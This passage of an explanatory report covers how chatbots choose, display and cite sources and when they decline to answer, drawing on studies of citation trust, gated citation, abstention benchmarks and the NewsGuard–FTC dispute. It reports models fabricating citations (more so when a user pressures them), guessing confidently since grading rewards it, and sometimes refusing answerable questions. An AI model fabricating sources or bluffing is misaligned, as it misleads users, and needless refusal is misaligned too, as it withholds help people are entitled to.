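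Better ratings also can't make up for a shortage of good pages in small languages. About 370,000 people speak Icelandic, and on many questions there may be few good pages in the language. A strict filter could then leave nothing, while a loose one could let in pages posted by campaign groups. Translating reliable foreign pages helps with questions about EU law, but much less with questions about Icelandic politics.

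### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

Ratings can also become a political and legal issue. NewsGuard, an American company, sells reliability ratings of news sites to advertisers and individual subscribers. According to NewsGuard, trained analysts score each site on nine apolitical criteria and publish their reasons along with the publisher's comments. Critics accuse it of favouring left-leaning outlets. Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote in November 2024 that NewsGuard had led advertising boycotts in order to censor conservative and independent media.

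The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that in May 2025 the FTC demanded records of NewsGuard's methods, communications and journalistic work going back to 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026, claiming that the FTC was punishing it for speech protected by the US Constitution. The FTC denied that its demand was retaliation and refused to withdraw it.

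In April 2026 the FTC settled with three large advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement bars them from directing advertisers' money according to views about the "veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the advertiser explicitly asks them to. A fourth group, Omnicom, was already under a similar condition from an earlier merger. The FTC then dropped its demand for records because the settlement had resolved the matter. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made things worse by cutting it off from more customers.

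A federal judge refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and appeals judges have questioned its lawyer about how the investigation and the merger settlement harmed it, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The appeal seems to be undecided.

The two sides disagree about more than whether the ratings are fair. The FTC (2026) describes its action against the agencies as a collusion case. If rival agencies agreed on which sites to avoid, that could harm competition even if every rating was accurate. NewsGuard argues that the government may not use its powers against a publisher because officials dislike its opinions, an argument that could be right even if some ratings were biased. A court could therefore decide the case without establishing how good the ratings are.

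The settlement applies to advertising agencies, not chatbot developers, but it shows the risk of relying on one supplier of ratings. A developer can reduce that risk by keeping a dated copy of the ratings used in each version of its product, if the licence allows, and by testing how much the chatbot's answers change with another supplier's ratings.

In July 2026 the FTC asked for public comments on a policy statement about AI accuracy. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt that the policy would let the government punish chatbot answers it considers too "woke".

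### Letting users choose

Giving users control over sources would take some of the decision away from companies and governments. A user could limit a question about unemployment to official statistics, or ask for only Icelandic news. Similarly, the advertising settlement still allows an agency to apply journalistic standards when a client asks for them.

Source settings work best for people who know which sources they want. People asking about an unfamiliar subject often don't know, and many people never change a setting, so the designer still has to choose a default. A sensible default for factual claims would favour primary sources and edited reporting, with a visible option to widen or narrow the search.

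## Showing sources to the reader

Readers can check an answer only with what the chatbot shows them. Even if the sources are excellent, a reader who gets ten titles at the bottom of the page has to work out which one supports which sentence.

### Four ways to display a source

In the invented standing-desk example, the chatbot cites a small trial with no comparison group for its claim that the desks reduced back pain by 40%, and leaves out a less favourable systematic review. It could display the trial in four ways:

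| Display | What the reader can check | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| List of references at the end | Whether the trial exists and who published it | Which sentence relies on it |
| Link after the claim | Whether the article reports the 40%, by reading it | Where in the article the figure is |
| Quoted passage with its location | The 40%, within seconds | Anything outside the passage, such as the lack of a comparison group |
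| Label, such as "small trial, no comparison group" | How much weight the claim can bear | How the chatbot chose the label, unless it links to the evidence |

None of these displays would reveal the missing review, because each describes only what the chatbot cited.

The most common way to show sources is to put citations directly after claims. They appear in 62% of the studies covered by *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of research on generating text with evidence. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, found these citations in all nine chatbots they examined in July 2025. Six of the nine also had a sidebar for references, and seven showed a preview when the user moved the mouse over a citation.

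A link looks the same whether the chatbot read the page or only an extract in the search results. Walters and colleagues found unfaithful citations in 6.4% of answers when the chatbot had read only extracts, compared with 2.3% when it cited a page it had opened. A designer could mark the pages that the chatbot opened.

### Citations and trust

Citations can make people trust an answer more even if nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, and some got random citations from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance.

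Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increased trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In their analysis, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random reduced that gain by 0.27. The remaining gain of about 0.13 points could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

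*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides better evidence from a much larger experiment, in which 4,927 American adults saw AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and inflation. References increased people's trust and their willingness to share the answer, and broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. However, the effect varied by subject and was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, which did not include those on vaccines and climate change.

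The two experiments may have produced different results on bad citations because their participants could see different things. In the study by Ding and colleagues, participants who moved the mouse over a random citation saw the address of an unrelated page, whereas an invented reference can look relevant until somebody tries to open it.

One useful effect of references in Li and Aral's experiment was that people who received them clicked more and spent longer on the results. A good display would raise trust in correct answers and lower it in wrong ones, so a designer shouldn't judge a display by how much it raises trust on average.

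### How often readers check

Most readers don't open most citations. In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants moved the mouse over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. Hovering showed only the web address, so participants must have read the sources even less often. Participants had less trust in the answers they checked, but the study can't show whether checking reduced their trust or they checked because they already had doubts.

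Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to use the nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of their answers. The instructions didn't mention references. Students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking about 12%. Their satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, and a student can read a source's name without hovering over it or clicking it. But ordinary users probably check sources less than these students did, because the students had been asked to judge accuracy.

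People say they are more careful than this. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time. That could include people who check only one answer in 20.

### Confidence labels and source icons

The survey was part of a study published in October 2026, which also included eight interviews and an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each participant in the experiment saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, about a physics problem, the dose of a blood-pressure drug or how to care for a snake plant. Some answers were wrong, and the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times the correct one.

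The screenshot had either no indicator or one of five:

- the words "high confidence" or "low confidence"
- the same words in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- source icons with a sentence suggesting high or low confidence

Participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.63. They rated answers at 3.77 when the screenshot expressed high confidence and 3.62 when it expressed low confidence. The researchers had assigned the confidence level at random, so it told participants nothing about accuracy, yet it affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct.

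Participants trusted answers slightly more with a plain confidence label or source icons than with a percentage, but no indicator changed trust significantly compared with showing none. The differences between indicators disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Participants trusted the medical answers least, whatever the indicator.

Warren and colleagues showed people screenshots, in which sources can't be opened, and measured only their opinions, so the experiment can't show whether indicators make people check the answer. In the interviews, participants interpreted "confidence" as the chance that the answer was right, how much of it was right, or how closely it matched its source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, and so saw no need to check it themselves.

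A label that describes the evidence, such as "one trial, 24 people", avoids some of this confusion because readers can check it, unlike "85% confident". But none of the experiments here tested labels for the strength of evidence, and a wrong label could mislead people as easily as the random confidence labels did.

### How users question answers

Users can also question a chatbot's answer in their next message. In a November 2026 study, Biswas and Lin examined 489,283 chatbot answers from two collections of real conversations, along with the user's reply to each. They used a language model to classify the replies to checkable answers. In 28.7% of those replies, the user asked for support, as in "What is your source?", or disputed the answer.

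Users questioned answers with a web address more often than answers without one. The ratio of requests for support to replies that simply moved on was 1.73 times as high after answers with a web address, and the ratio of disputes to replies that moved on was 1.86 times as high, allowing for differences such as subject and length. Links may prompt questions, or chatbots may supply them more often when a user is already doubtful, but the study can't separate these explanations.

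Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least about 70% of answers. Expressions of uncertainty had little effect overall, but in technical help they were associated more with requests for support than with disputes.

The records don't include clicks, so a user who opened a link, was satisfied and moved on counts as having accepted the answer without checking. A user who asks "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although the reply comes from the same system that may have made the mistake. One person reviewed a sample of the model's labels and agreed with about nine in ten, but nobody measured how many requests and disputes the model missed.

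### Making the evidence easier to inspect

People use evidence when it is easy to reach. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants relied on evidence in every condition, though less often when the system also gave a written explanation. They tried to work out which sources were reliable even though the sources' names had been removed. Designers therefore have reason to put the publisher's name beside each quotation, and not to let the chatbot's explanation replace the quotation.

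*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) adds a more elaborate display to OpenScholar. When a reader clicks on a sentence, the system splits it into separate claims. For each claim, it counts the supporting and contradicting passages, and separates a paper's own findings from its reports of other people's work. The reader can view any passage highlighted in its original paper, or follow a second-hand report to the study it cites.

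Fifteen medical and graduate students reviewed one claim with this display and another with a chatbot that answers questions about papers, then rewrote each claim from memory. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.0 with the display and 2.9 with the chatbot. Students opened a median of 20 passages in the original papers. But they had been told to review the evidence, so the result shows that the display helps people who are already checking, and it may do nothing for those who ignore links.

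The counts could also mislead because they count passages rather than studies, so one paper with ten relevant sentences could outweigh four papers with one each. The system searches only the sources that the answer cited, so it would still miss the systematic review in the standing-desk example. The prototype is too slow for a commercial chatbot, and the researchers had to find some of the second-hand sources themselves.

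### Citing only supplied sources

A display is of little use if the citation is fabricated. Developers can prevent this by letting the model cite only documents that the system has supplied, and having software enforce the rule:

1. The system gives each document an identifier, such as D1 or D2.
2. The model writes its answer and puts an identifier after each claim.
3. Software compares the identifiers with the list and rejects any that aren't on it.
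4. Software replaces the valid identifiers with the title, authors and link from its own records.

The model never writes the bibliographic details, so it can't get them wrong. It can still cite D1 for a claim that D1 doesn't support. This failure is common even when the cited page is real.

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) tested a weaker version in August 2026, in which a prompt told the model to obey the rule but no software enforced it. Two OpenAI models were given four real papers and asked for a literature review on six topics, with a citation for each. The papers didn't cover two of the topics. In the ungated condition, the models could cite anything they remembered. In the gated condition, they could cite only the four papers and had to mark missing evidence with a placeholder.

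| Model | Condition | Fabricated citations | Missing topics marked as gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Ungated | 0 of 120 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Gated | 0 of 108 | 58 of 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | Ungated | 34 of 135 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | Gated | 0 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

None of the 168 citations in the gated condition was fabricated. However, only the GPT-5.2 results are evidence that the rule prevents fabrication, because GPT-4o mini, the weaker model, fabricated no citations in either condition. Without the gate, GPT-4o mini wrote confidently about all 60 missing topics without citing any sources.

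The gated prompt also made two changes at once: it restricted the sources and gave the model an acceptable way to admit a gap. Naboulsi's experiments suggest that the second change alone could have prevented many fabrications. Automatic scoring identified which papers the models cited, but on the topics that the papers did cover, nobody checked whether the cited papers supported the text.

A model can also break a rule in its prompt when the user pushes against it. In a smaller follow-up, the user told the model that the editor wouldn't accept placeholders and wanted real citations. GPT-4o mini then supplied a fabricated or forbidden citation for 26 of 36 missing topics, and GPT-5.2 did so for 2 of 24. Software would have rejected those citations whatever the user said, but it would need another rule to catch claims with no citation.

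### Exact quotations and the claims drawn from them

Some systems, such as Anthropic's web search tool, return a quoted passage along with each citation. Seo and colleagues note that such citations arrive in separate data fields, so a developer's software doesn't have to pick them out of the answer's text.

A quotation is certain to be exact only if software copies it from the stored document, because a model that writes out the passage may change the wording. Kambhamettu and colleagues found that the passages GPT-5.1 extracted were not always word for word, which made some of them hard to locate in the papers. Better prompting reduced the problem. A developer can also have software search the document for each quotation and reject any it can't find.

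This guarantees that the quotation is accurate, but not that the chatbot draws a valid inference from it. Suppose the standing-desk article contains the sentence "Mean pain scores fell by 40% over four weeks", and the chatbot quotes it exactly to support the claim that standing desks reduce back pain by 40%. The claim implies that the desks caused the change and that other people can expect the same, but the quotation only describes a change in one group of volunteers.

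Showing the paragraph around the cited passage would help if that paragraph describes how the researchers ran the trial. A second model that checks whether each passage supports its claim can be wrong too, so the reader still needs to see the passage.

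## Declining to answer

When a chatbot has no good source for a claim, it has to decide whether to make the claim. Researchers call it abstention when a system declines to answer, or to supply a citation, because the basis is too weak.

### Four responses to thin evidence

Suppose the 24-person trial were the only research on standing desks and back pain. A chatbot could respond in four ways:

| Response | Example | Main risk |
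|---|---|---|
| Refuse the question | "I can't answer that." | The user doesn't even learn that a trial exists |
| Refuse only the citation | "Changing position may help, but I have no source I can confirm." | The claim may be wrong, and the user has nothing to check |
| Answer and state how weak the evidence is | "One trial of 24 people reported less pain, but it had no comparison group." | The user may remember only "less pain" |
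| Refer the user to a person or document | "A physiotherapist can look at how you sit." | The user may not be able to see one |

Stating the weakness is best here because the chatbot has something true and useful to report. Refusing only the citation suits requests for a paper the model can't identify, and Claude Opus 4.8 did this for about half of them. A referral makes sense when the answer depends on facts the chatbot lacks, such as a patient's test results. Outright refusal suits questions on which anything the chatbot wrote would be a guess.

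Tests of abstention often group these responses together. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) has a separate category for demands for unverifiable references, but it labels each question as one the model should either refuse or answer. These labels don't easily fit a reply that answers the question and withholds only the reference.

### How grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. A right answer usually earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess at a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while declining to answer has no chance. If two models know the same facts but only one answers "I don't know" when unsure, the one that always guesses will score higher.

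The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but "I don't know" might still score lower than a passable answer with invented facts. Web search reduces the need to guess, but guessing can still score better than declining to answer.

In a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

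| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told always to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

A leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini was wrong more than three times as often. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers rose by 55.9 points, or nearly ten extra wrong answers for each extra right one.

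Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it gave no answer. These percentages follow from the scores they report:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
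| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut wrong answers by a third for Claude and by about two thirds for the other models. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's chatbots comes from benchmarks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a more direct way that benchmarks can lead to guessing. Developers also use some of them as training signals, and on the mathematics set GSM8K a model that declines gets no reward. But developers can penalise wrong answers in their own training however public leaderboards score them, so benchmarks aren't solely to blame. Those developers include OpenAI, where most of the 2025 paper's researchers worked.

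### A threshold for answering

The proposed remedy is to make wrong answers cost something and to state the cost in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The result is positive only when p is greater than t. To get the best score, a model should therefore answer when its confidence is above the threshold and decline when it is below.

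With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so declining is better. At 80% confidence, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so answering is better.

A higher threshold reduces both errors and coverage, the share of questions that the model answers. In an invented example, a model is asked 100 questions in five groups of 20. Its confidence is 95% on each question in the first group, 80% in the second, and 60%, 40% and 20% in the others. Its confidence matches its accuracy, so it would get 19 of the first group right, 16 of the second, and so on.

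| Threshold | Penalty | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 41 | 41% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 60% | 13 | 22% | 12 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 40% | 5 | 12.5% | 24 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 20% | 1 | 5% | 40 |

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 prevents four wrong answers but also withholds 16 right ones. That is worthwhile for questions about drug doses, but not for a pub quiz. No single threshold suits a general-purpose chatbot, so Kalai and colleagues want the threshold included in the question.

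Researchers usually credit the idea of declining to answer below a confidence threshold to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Telling the model the penalty for an error is newer. The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time will keep answering at t = 0.75 and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

### Whether models follow the rule

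The four large models in the consistency experiment declined more often as the stated threshold rose. But without the check, each still gave so many wrong answers at penalties of 3 and 9 that it would have scored better by declining every question.

Small models may hardly respond to the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models were mostly reacting to the wording, though an evaluator who saw only the 91% might conclude that they were weighing the risk.

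Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they didn't have to estimate their own confidence. They scored about 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it.

Other wording can also have a large effect on how often a model declines. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), Google's Gemma declined 31.9 percentage points less often when an earlier turn in the conversation had confidently given an answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss declined 41.3 points more often when the user insisted on a claim. However, the user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and a reply of "I can't confirm that" counted as declining.

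A developer can take the decision away from the model and let software apply the threshold:

1. The model answers the question.
2. In a fresh conversation, the system asks the model whether that answer is correct and records the probability it gives to "yes".
3. The developer corrects these probabilities using questions with known answers.
4. Software withholds any answer whose corrected probability is below the threshold.

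This guarantees that coverage never rises when the threshold does. In Moon's tests, the method clearly beat the "I abstain" line at t = 0.5 when Moon corrected the probabilities using the same questions as the test. It did worse than the line at t = 0.75 when the correction came from one set of trivia questions and was applied to another. A developer would therefore have to recalibrate the method on the kind of question users ask.

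### How often current models decline

The usual baseline is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, June 2025), which tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining on average.

Models have since improved a great deal on questions that do have known answers. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, tests what models recall without searching. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. In November 2025 the best score was 4.8, and only three models were above zero. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy and gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score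 of 67, with 79% of answers right.

Those two figures imply that Fable 5.2 was wrong on about 12% of the questions and declined, or answered only partly, on 9%. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Subtracting one point per error amounts to a threshold of 0.5. With the same answers, the model would score about 43 at a penalty of 3 and about −29 at a penalty of 9, although it might decline more often if told about the penalty.

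Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully right. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. As with fabrication rates, a model can score low by declining nearly everything. Accuracy alone can mislead too. In Artificial Analysis's ranking from around April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but came third on the net score with 20, which implies that 37% of its answers were wrong.

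Developers report similar measurements in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests. Anthropic states that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it can't look anything up. It gives more right and more wrong answers, and its net score is slightly lower. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. So newer models aren't always better at declining when they should, even within one company.

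Chatbots that search must also decide when to stop looking. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked one leading model from each of six companies 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. The folder held only the relevant documents in one condition and many irrelevant ones as well in the other. A model that used up its search budget had to answer with what it had found.

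| Model | Wrong answers given freely, relevant documents only | Wrong answers given freely, full folder | Forced answers, full folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 10.6% | 5.7% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.1% | 9.8% | 20% |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.8% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 17.1% | 25.2% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 13.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.8% | 32.5% | 0% |

Four models gave more wrong answers when the evidence was harder to find. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave fewer, but only because they were still searching when the budget ran out. When forced to answer, they were right 72% and 44% of the time, respectively. Under the threshold rule, Fable's forced answers were worth giving at t = 0.5 but not at 0.75, and GPT's weren't worth giving at either. The test didn't let the models decline, so it doesn't show whether they would have followed the rule themselves.

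### Withdrawing answers by topic

A company can also decline by switching off answers on a subject, without estimating confidence. Google did this in January 2026 with AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Gregory (2026), in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, reports that a *Guardian* investigation had found false and misleading health information in them. Google then removed the summaries for two searches, one for the normal range for liver blood tests and one for the normal range for liver function tests.

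According to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*, the AI Overviews gave ranges for test results without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. A person with serious liver disease could have concluded from them that an abnormal result was healthy.

Google says that Overviews appear only when it has high confidence in their quality, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. It also said that its clinicians had reviewed the material and that not all of the *Guardian*'s examples were inaccurate. If Google was applying a confidence rule, the liver summaries still passed it. Withdrawing a topic is a useful backstop for such failures because it works even when the system assigns high confidence to a wrong answer.

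Blocking Google's AI Overviews for particular searches removes good answers along with bad ones, and another patient may word the same question in a way the block doesn't cover. Overviews reportedly stayed up for cancer and mental health, where experts had also criticised them. Google doesn't comment on individual removals, so outsiders can't tell what rule it applied or whether anyone looked for similar errors elsewhere.

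Although doctors know a good deal about liver tests, the summaries left out the conditions on which the answer depends. A referral would have fixed this, for example by telling patients that ranges vary and that they should compare their result with the range on the laboratory's own report or ask their doctor.

### Doubt about the model and doubt about the evidence

"I don't know" can mean that the model lacks the answer or that nobody has it. A model can be unsure of a well-established fact, such as the year of a treaty, because its training text rarely mentioned it. It can also be rightly certain that the evidence on a question is poor.

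*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a system that makes the two judgments separately. It splits a scientific claim into conditions, checks each against the evidence, and only then decides whether it has enough evidence to give a verdict. A chatbot that merges the two judgments can make two opposite mistakes. It may reply "I don't know" instead of telling the user that researchers don't know either, so the user keeps looking for an answer that doesn't exist. Or it may report that "the evidence is limited" when its own search missed plentiful evidence.

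The remedies differ as well. More searching can fill a gap in the model's knowledge, but it can't strengthen a weak body of research.

The threshold rule can handle both kinds of doubt if the chatbot applies it to each statement it is about to make, not to the question as a whole. In the standing-desk example, the model might be 50% confident that the desks reduce pain and 95% confident that one uncontrolled trial is too little evidence to tell. At t = 0.75, it should withhold the first statement and make the second. Kalai and colleagues similarly propose that a model give the most useful response in which its confidence reaches the threshold. If it is unsure of a birthday, for instance, it could give the season instead of the date.

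AA-Omniscience can't measure this skill because every question in it has a known answer. A model could rank first on it and still describe a weak trial as proof.

### What refusing costs

In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain eliminated wrong answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in a small test, but both then declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. These models are old, but the trade-off is general. Caution had a greater drawback for the Icelandic EU service, because its archive lacked answers to about half of the questions.

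The Phoenix-VL report measures both errors. Prudence is the share of unanswerable questions that the model correctly refuses, and over-conservativeness is the share of answerable ones that it wrongly refuses. The final score is the average of prudence and 100% minus over-conservativeness. A model that refuses 90% of the unanswerable questions and 20% of the answerable ones scores 85%. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 50%. The formula gives the two errors equal weight, but a wrong answer about a drug dose should count for more than a wrongful refusal.

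*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests both whether chatbots decline when they should answer and whether they answer when they should decline. It asks each multiple-choice question twice, once with the right answer among the options and once with another wrong answer in its place. Chatbots should answer the first version and decline the second.

None of these scores counts what users do after a refusal. Some will give up, some will see a professional, and others will turn to a forum or a less careful chatbot. The threshold rule gives declining a score of 0, as if the user then learned nothing either way. Suppose instead that a share s of refused users go to another source, which is right with probability r, and believe what they find. Declining then has an expected score of s × (r − t)/(1 − t), and answering is better when:

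p > (1 − s) × t + s × r

The new threshold is a weighted average of the old one and the reliability of the other source. With t = 0.75, if half the users turn to a forum that is right 45% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.60. An answer with 60% confidence would be withheld under the original rule, but now it does no more harm than a refusal. If half the users instead ask a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.85.

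So a refusal that includes a useful referral is safer than a bare one, and a chatbot that can offer one can reasonably decline more often. But nobody seems to have measured how many refused users look elsewhere or how reliable their next source is, so the claim that refusals drive people to worse sources is plausible but untested. That claim is also a weak reason to answer every health question, since the five chatbots in the *BMJ Open* test refused only two of 250 questions and gave problematic answers to about half.
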